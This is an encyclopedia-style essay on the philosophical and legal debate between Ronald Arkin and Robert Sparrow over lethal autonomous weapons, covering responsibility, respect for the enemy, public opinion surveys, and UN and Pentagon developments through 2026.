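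*Debating Killer Robots* describes responsibility as a major source of tension that day. Arkin held that a human is always involved at some point, and that whoever gives the machine its task is responsible for what it does. He called the robots "agents that make decisions that human beings have told them to make". He said soldiers are no different in this respect, since armies try to train them into unthinking automatons.

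In reply, the commentary describes a case in which a commander sends Soldier B on a lawful mission, with little or no further contact, and Soldier B kills civilians. We would blame Soldier B, because he made his own decisions, and would blame the commander only if the orders had been patently illegal. The law is somewhat stricter on commanders, who can also be liable for failing to prevent crimes they had reason to expect. The case is still a good answer to Arkin's claim that soldiers are no different, because a soldier who commits a crime on a lawful mission can stand trial for it and a robot can't.

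Arkin would do better to drop the comparison with soldiers and treat the robot as a tool, since nobody thinks a torpedo takes over responsibility from the officer who fired it. But his humanitarian case presents the robot as exercising better judgement than a soldier, and a robot becomes less like a torpedo as it exercises more judgement.

By 2016, Sparrow had narrowed his claim. He acknowledged that the argument from responsibility was controversial, and suspected that it depends on a "richer and more demanding" idea of autonomy than the ability to choose targets without oversight. At least some of the weapons then in development seemed likely to have no agency and would simply carry out their users' intentions. For those weapons, Arkin's answer in the debate looks right. The responsibility gap remains a problem for machines that form their own aims or learn in ways their users can't anticipate.

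### Respect for the enemy

Sparrow's remaining objection concerns the people whom a robot may lawfully kill. He develops it in *Robots and respect* and returned to the subject in a later essay, *Robots and Respect Revisited*. He starts from the American philosopher Thomas Nagel's argument in "War and Massacre" (1972) that the limits on conduct in war do not rest only on reducing harm. Nagel thought that whatever we intentionally do to another person must be aimed at him "as a subject". It should express an attitude towards him, not just towards the situation, and he should be able to recognise this.

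On Nagel's account, as Sparrow applies it, even killing someone can meet this condition, because a soldier who shoots an enemy fighter is responding to that person's part in the fighting. When the soldier holds fire because someone is a civilian, he recognises that person's right not to be attacked. On this view, distinguishing between fighters and civilians is a way of treating other people as people, even in war.

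If we think of the robot as doing the killing, nobody has this relationship with the victim. A machine has sorted him into a category and fired, and Sparrow writes that "in some fundamental sense there is no one who decides" whether he lives or dies. This would be true even if the robot never made a mistake, so improving its accuracy would not answer the objection.

Sparrow recognises that this version depends on treating the robot itself as the killer, which seems wrong unless it is a moral agent. If the robot is a tool, the relationship that matters is between its victims and the officer who launches it. That officer won't know who the victims are, but neither do people who lay landmines or fire cruise missiles at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away. If they can still respect the people they kill, it is hard to see why the officer couldn't. Sparrow adds that the comparison could instead make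 us more uneasy about the older weapons, and most states have banned anti-personnel mines by treaty.

The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* takes a middle position, arguing that humans maintain respect for the people affected to the extent that they still make the decision to kill. An officer who sends a robot after a particular convoy he has been watching would keep more of that decision than one who releases it to hunt for targets across a province for a month.

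### What sending a robot expresses

Sparrow has a second version of the argument, which applies to robots that are only tools. He thinks that an officer can disrespect people by how he chooses to kill them, because of what the method expresses. He compares this to mutilating a corpse, which causes the dead soldier no suffering but is still a war crime. What counts as mutilation depends partly on convention and may change over time, but the duty to treat the dead with respect is more fundamental. Sparrow believes that most people already see killing by robot as profoundly disrespectful, and that this shared understanding helps to make it so.

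Defenders of autonomous weapons have pointed out that a Hellfire missile kills in the same way whether a robot, a remotely piloted drone or a helicopter crew fires it. Sparrow replies that an officer who sends a robot is using the whole system as a weapon, including the machine that decides where the missile goes, and not just the missile. This is a fair reply, because the objection does not depend on how much the victim suffers.

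Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow*, argue that the difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones is illusory. They also dispute Sparrow's appeal to respect. If sending soldiers would be permissible, and robots would probably cause fewer civilian casualties, they think sending the robots is consistent with an intuitive understanding of respect.

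Sparrow's objection concerns respect for the fighters a robot kills, while the lives saved are those of civilians. But an army owes respect to both. If the wrong done to the fighters lies only in what the method of killing expresses, it seems too slight to outweigh the lives of civilians who would otherwise die. Similarly, few people would think that a town in an epidemic should let the disease spread rather than burn bodies that custom says it should bury. Saving civilians is a weaker reason to use robots where hardly any are at risk, as in submarine warfare.

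### How widely people share the revulsion

Sparrow's second version also depends on what the public thinks. His evidence was a 2013 survey of Americans by the political scientist Charli Carpenter, in which 39 per cent strongly opposed autonomous weapons and 16 per cent somewhat opposed them. Carpenter did not ask respondents why. Some may have doubted that the technology would work, and others may have opposed most weapons.

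Later polls found somewhat more opposition. Christopher Intagliata reported for *Scientific American* that 61 per cent of adults polled in 26 countries opposed killer robots, up from 56 per cent two years earlier. In a survey that Human Rights Watch published in 2021, 41.9 per cent of respondents were strongly opposed and 19.4 per cent somewhat opposed. This survey also asked opponents why, and 66.2 per cent of them (about 40 per cent of all respondents) agreed that the weapons would "cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill".

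These results show widespread unease, but they do not show the shared convention that Sparrow's argument needs. Nearly everyone recognises that mutilating a corpse is disrespectful, but only a minority of respondents gave a moral reason for opposing autonomous weapons, and they may have meant something other than disrespect for the enemy. The surveys are also several years old, and attitudes may have changed since.

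Jenkins and Purves accept that public aversion counts against a technology, but argue that many things sway public opinion and only some of them bear on what is right. Sparrow could answer that conventions of respect don't need an independent justification. A visitor who ignores a family's mourning customs insults the family even if the customs have no deeper rationale. This gives us a reason to follow such conventions, but usually not a strong enough reason to justify letting people die.

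Sparrow concedes that a case based on convention is much weaker than critics of autonomous weapons might like, but he thinks it is strong enough to justify seeking a ban. He also accepts that the revulsion could fade if armies use these weapons and people get used to them, as they did with artillery and submarines. In that case, he says, the argument that such killing is disrespectful would eventually no longer apply. But he suspects the outrage will grow if a ban succeeds, because people will want to preserve the distinction between themselves and machines.

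## How the dispute entered the wider debate on autonomous weapons

The campaign against autonomous weapons had begun before Arkin and Sparrow debated at Georgia Tech in November 2013. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control issued its mission statement in 2009. In 2012, Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, a report subtitled "The Case against Killer Robots", and the US Department of Defense issued a directive on autonomy in weapons. A coalition of non-governmental organisations then launched a campaign for a treaty.

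The phrase "responsibility gap" fits Sparrow's 2007 argument, but Andreas Matthias had already used it in the title of a 2004 article about learning machines. Sparrow cites the political theorist Heather Roff for applying it to weapons.

Sparrow and Arkin's influence is easiest to see in works that answer them by name. Ryan Tonkens, a philosopher, published "The Case against Robotic Warfare: A Response to Arkin" in 2012, in the same journal that had published Arkin's argument two years earlier. In 2016, Jenkins and Purves published a reply to Sparrow's argument about respect.

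### Two rounds with Arkin's critics

In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow presents much of the earlier literature as two rounds of argument between Arkin and his critics. The first is about whether robots could ever meet Arkin's standard. Sparrow refers readers to Tonkens for a critique of Arkin's reasons for expecting better conduct from robots. He also cites *Losing Humanity* and two 2012 articles by the British roboticist Noel Sharkey for the point that existing robots are very far from outperforming soldiers. Arkin's whole case assumes that armies will use these robots anyway, and Sharkey challenges this in the title of one of the articles, "The Evitability of Autonomous Robot Warfare".

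Sparrow sides with the critics in this round and adds his own objections to the ethical governor. In the second round, he offers two replies on Arkin's behalf that he finds "more compelling": robots could work in restricted domains, and they might only have to do better than human soldiers. On the first, Sparrow notes that Marcello Guarini and Paul Bello had already conceded in 2012 that in some very restricted settings it might be reasonable to treat everyone carrying a weapon as a combatant.

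Because of the restricted domains, Sparrow concludes from the second round that autonomous weapons are not "inherently indiscriminate", contrary to what some critics had said. Campaigners therefore can't argue that all such weapons are already illegal under the laws of war, which prohibit weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military target. A complete ban needs another justification, and Sparrow looks for it in respect for the enemy.

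In the two rounds, Arkin represents a position that others were also defending, often for different reasons. The lawyers Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, for example, published an essay in 2013 subtitled "Why a Ban Won't Work and How the Laws of War Can". Arkin cites the essay, but he has never been content to rely on existing law alone.

### A moratorium or a prohibition

Arkin debated Sharkey before diplomats at the United Nations in Geneva on 13 May 2014. Siegel (2014) reported in *Ron Arkin and Noel Sharkey debate lethal autonomous weapons at UN* that the debate opened a four-day meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon.

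The following year, Arkin put his policy in writing for other computer scientists. *Counterpoint* (Arkin 2015) supports a moratorium "on the development and deployment of this technology", at least until states agree on what they are regulating and somebody has determined whether the technology can really save civilians. He thinks banning the weapons before anyone knows this would be premature, and would ignore a moral duty to use technology against the atrocities and mistakes that soldiers commit. He suggests thinking of a robot as something like a smarter cruise missile that could decide when *not* to fire.

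A moratorium on development seems unlikely to produce the evidence needed to end it. Arkin also calls for a "robust research agenda", so he presumably wants to allow research while keeping armies from obtaining the weapons. He doesn't say where research stops and development starts. That line would be difficult to draw for software that recognises targets, since an army could use the same program in a laboratory test and in a weapon.

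In *Counterpoint*, Arkin also challenges his fellow researchers. He writes that if they believe machines can never behave better than soldiers, even in narrow battlefield situations, they are in effect saying that artificial intelligence is unattainable. That doesn't follow, because a researcher could expect machines to match human judgement one day and still doubt that armies would test them properly or keep them to the narrow missions Arkin has in mind.

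Arkin makes a more useful suggestion almost in passing, when he welcomes other technical approaches, such as software that advises soldiers on ethics while they fight. Combined with a remotely operated robot, such software could provide many of the benefits Arkin expects from autonomy. Because the operator would not be in danger, he could wait, and the software could combine reports from many sensors and warn him when he was ignoring contrary evidence. This would work less well where the radio link failed or the fighting was too fast for a person to follow.

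Those conditions also push armies towards autonomy. Sparrow points out that satellite capacity limits how many remotely piloted aircraft an army can fly, and that submarines have to stay out of contact to avoid detection. He thinks a global treaty may be the only way to stop these weapons from being built, because each state fears falling behind the others.

Sparrow wants that treaty to prohibit both development and deployment, because he thinks killing people by robot disrespects them. This argument objects to using the weapons at all, whatever the results, so the complaint that a ban is premature has little force against it. He compares the campaign with earlier ones against chemical weapons and cluster munitions. People argued about those weapons for years before treaties prohibited them, and later came to regard the treaties as recognition of something that had been true all along. Sparrow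 admits that using a treaty to declare a weapon evil in itself is unsettling, since such evil is supposed to be evident without one.

The comparison with gas and cluster bombs is weaker than it first appears, because campaigners could point to the harm those weapons had done, whereas Sparrow's argument is meant to apply even to a robot with a perfect record. He also leaves open whether states would sign or keep to a treaty banning autonomous weapons, and whether it would be worth the military advantage they gave up.

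For now, a moratorium and a prohibition would forbid much the same things, but they would differ if a robot passed its tests. Suppose that an autonomous submarine-hunter had never attacked a civilian ship in years of trials. Arkin would have reason to lift the moratorium for it, but Sparrow's treaty would still prohibit it, because his objection concerns respect for the crew of the submarine it sinks. Banning it would lead to few civilian deaths, but the military disadvantage could be large.

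The two men also define autonomous weapons differently, which would affect what a treaty covered. Arkin counts the Phalanx gun as a simple autonomous weapon. Sparrow's 2016 definition also requires some uncertainty about what the weapon will attack and why, even when it works perfectly, partly to separate automatic systems such as the Phalanx from the weapons that worry him. A treaty based on his definition would let navies keep defences they have had for decades, but uncertainty comes in degrees, and manufacturers would have a strong incentive to describe their products as predictable.

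### Whether the law asks for better machines

Neither Sparrow nor Arkin had figures for how robots behave in war. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review* in December 2025, argues that autonomous weapons can be lawful without such figures, because distinction is a rule about attacks and only secondarily about weapons. An anti-tank weapon is not unlawful just because it sometimes mistakes a bulldozer for a tank. The commander has to consider whether there are bulldozers in the area, how much destroying the tanks matters and whether a less harmful weapon is available.

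The article rejects the view, which Sparrow shares, that a robot must recognise intentions before it can respect surrender. The law protects a fighter who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender" and does not require the attacker to guess his thoughts. According to the article, machines can reliably recognise a person laying down his weapon and raising his hands, and some already have this ability. This answer works well for a soldier on foot, because his sincerity matters less once he has dropped his rifle and given up the means to fight. It helps less with a damaged tank whose crew have no clear way to signal surrender.

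Wounded soldiers are a harder case. The law judges attackers by the information reasonably available to them, so it expects more of an infantryman looking into a trench than of a pilot firing on it from a fast jet. The article applies the same principle to robots, whose distance and sensors would determine what the law could expect of them. Commanders would then have to restrict where they used the more limited machines. This may well be the correct reading of the law, but it weakens the link between obeying the law and sparing people. Arkin promised robots that would see more than soldiers do, but under this reading a robot too crude to notice that a man is unconscious might lawfully kill him, while a soldier standing over him could not.

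The article also gives a more optimistic view than either Arkin or Sparrow of wars in which fighters wear no uniform. It suggests that a robot could treat everyone as a civilian until they visibly joined the fighting, for example by aiming a rifle at friendly troops. Lookouts and people phoning in mortar strikes would often escape, because the robot couldn't be sure what they were doing. Arkin hopes for this kind of restraint from a machine that doesn't need to protect itself, but an army under mortar fire might not accept it.

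The article's main example is an enemy command centre in a city, usually with five to ten civilians inside. The centre is so valuable that up to 20 civilian deaths would be proportionate. A commander can drop a precision-guided bomb, which would kill everyone in the building, or send in a small armed drone that recognises uniforms well and weapons less well. The drone would kill all the soldiers and also three to five civilians, because it would mistake brooms for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols. According to the article, choosing the bomb would be illegal, because the law requires attackers to take feasible precautions to minimise civilian harm. The commander would therefore have a legal duty to use the robot, in addition to the moral duty that Arkin had suggested might exist.

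An obvious objection is that the bomb kills the cleaners as a side effect, whereas the drone picks them out and shoots them. The article's reply is that a drone is not an agent and so can't attack anyone in the legal sense. The attacker is the commander, who directs both weapons at the same command centre. The reply seems reasonable from the cleaners' point of view, since the drone at least gives some of them a chance of surviving.

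But the example leaves out sending soldiers, which is the option Arkin's claim is about. Soldiers might recognise a broom and kill fewer civilians than the drone, or they might panic and kill more. The figures are invented, so they can't show which is more likely. The example shows what the law would require if a commander already knew how often each weapon went wrong.

The reply also depends on the view that a robot only carries out its user's decision. By 2016 Sparrow accepted this for some weapons. The article extends it to weapons that use machine learning, arguing that they too merely "execute processes". Its test is whether a weapon is predictable enough for a particular mission. This test is sensible, but a commander can apply it only if someone has measured how the weapon behaves in conditions like those of the mission.

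The stated aim of ASIMOV, a US military research programme, is to develop benchmarks to "objectively and quantitatively measure the ethical difficulty" of future uses of autonomy, and the readiness of systems to handle them. *Should a robot decide who dies on the battlefield?*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece critical of autonomous weapons, quotes this aim. Such benchmarks could replace some of the guesswork in Arkin's argument. For instance, a commander might learn that a system coped well with tanks in open country but badly with crowds.

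To test Arkin's claim, however, researchers would have to give soldiers the same cases and compare the results. They would also need evidence that a good score predicted good conduct in battle, where the enemy is trying to deceive the machine. ASIMOV's aim refers to "military operational values", so somebody has to decide which values count and how much weight each gets. Arkin's group faced the same problem when it filled in the governor's table of acceptable civilian harm.

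### Geneva and Washington in late 2026

Governments have not waited for this evidence, but they have not chosen between prohibition and regulation. Before a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in November 2026, seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed negotiations on binding rules. The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 member states can block a decision. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the United States, Russia and other major military powers prevented the conference from authorising treaty negotiations. The conference instead gave a group of government experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument. States will decide afterwards whether to make it binding.

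The United States favoured voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. Most of the participating governments replied that those laws were not designed for automated targeting. Arkin mentioned in 2015 that some people thought existing law might be adequate, but he still wanted a moratorium. Voluntary norms would not guarantee even a moratorium, because a state could abandon them at any time.

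Support for a binding agreement is wide, but sources describe its extent differently. Stop Killer Robots' headline is *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, whereas Jurist describes the 98 as "supporting or open to negotiating" one. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules, which it wants to preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force.

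Arkin also used the phrase "meaningful human control" in *Counterpoint*, where he proposed to secure such control through runtime overrides. If a text promised meaningful human control without defining it, governments could sign it whether they wanted to prohibit or permit robots that attack unless someone stops them.

Delay is a problem if armies adopt the weapons in the meantime. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports activists as saying that armed drones able to strike independently have already been used to some extent in conflict zones, though not widely. Field use could provide the data that Arkin lacked, if armies recorded and released it. It would also make both his moratorium and Sparrow's prohibition harder to obtain, since states would have to give up weapons they already relied on.

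The United States is preparing to use autonomous systems more widely. On 30 September, Peniston (2026) reported in *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced plans for what would be the military's twelfth combatant command. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that by 2 December the officials in charge had set near-term deadlines for the work. Armies also call a system autonomous when it only navigates or searches by itself, so the plan alone doesn't show that machines will attack without human approval. In July, Tan (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that there was still no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. In 2015, Arkin wanted a moratorium to last at least until people agreed on a definition.
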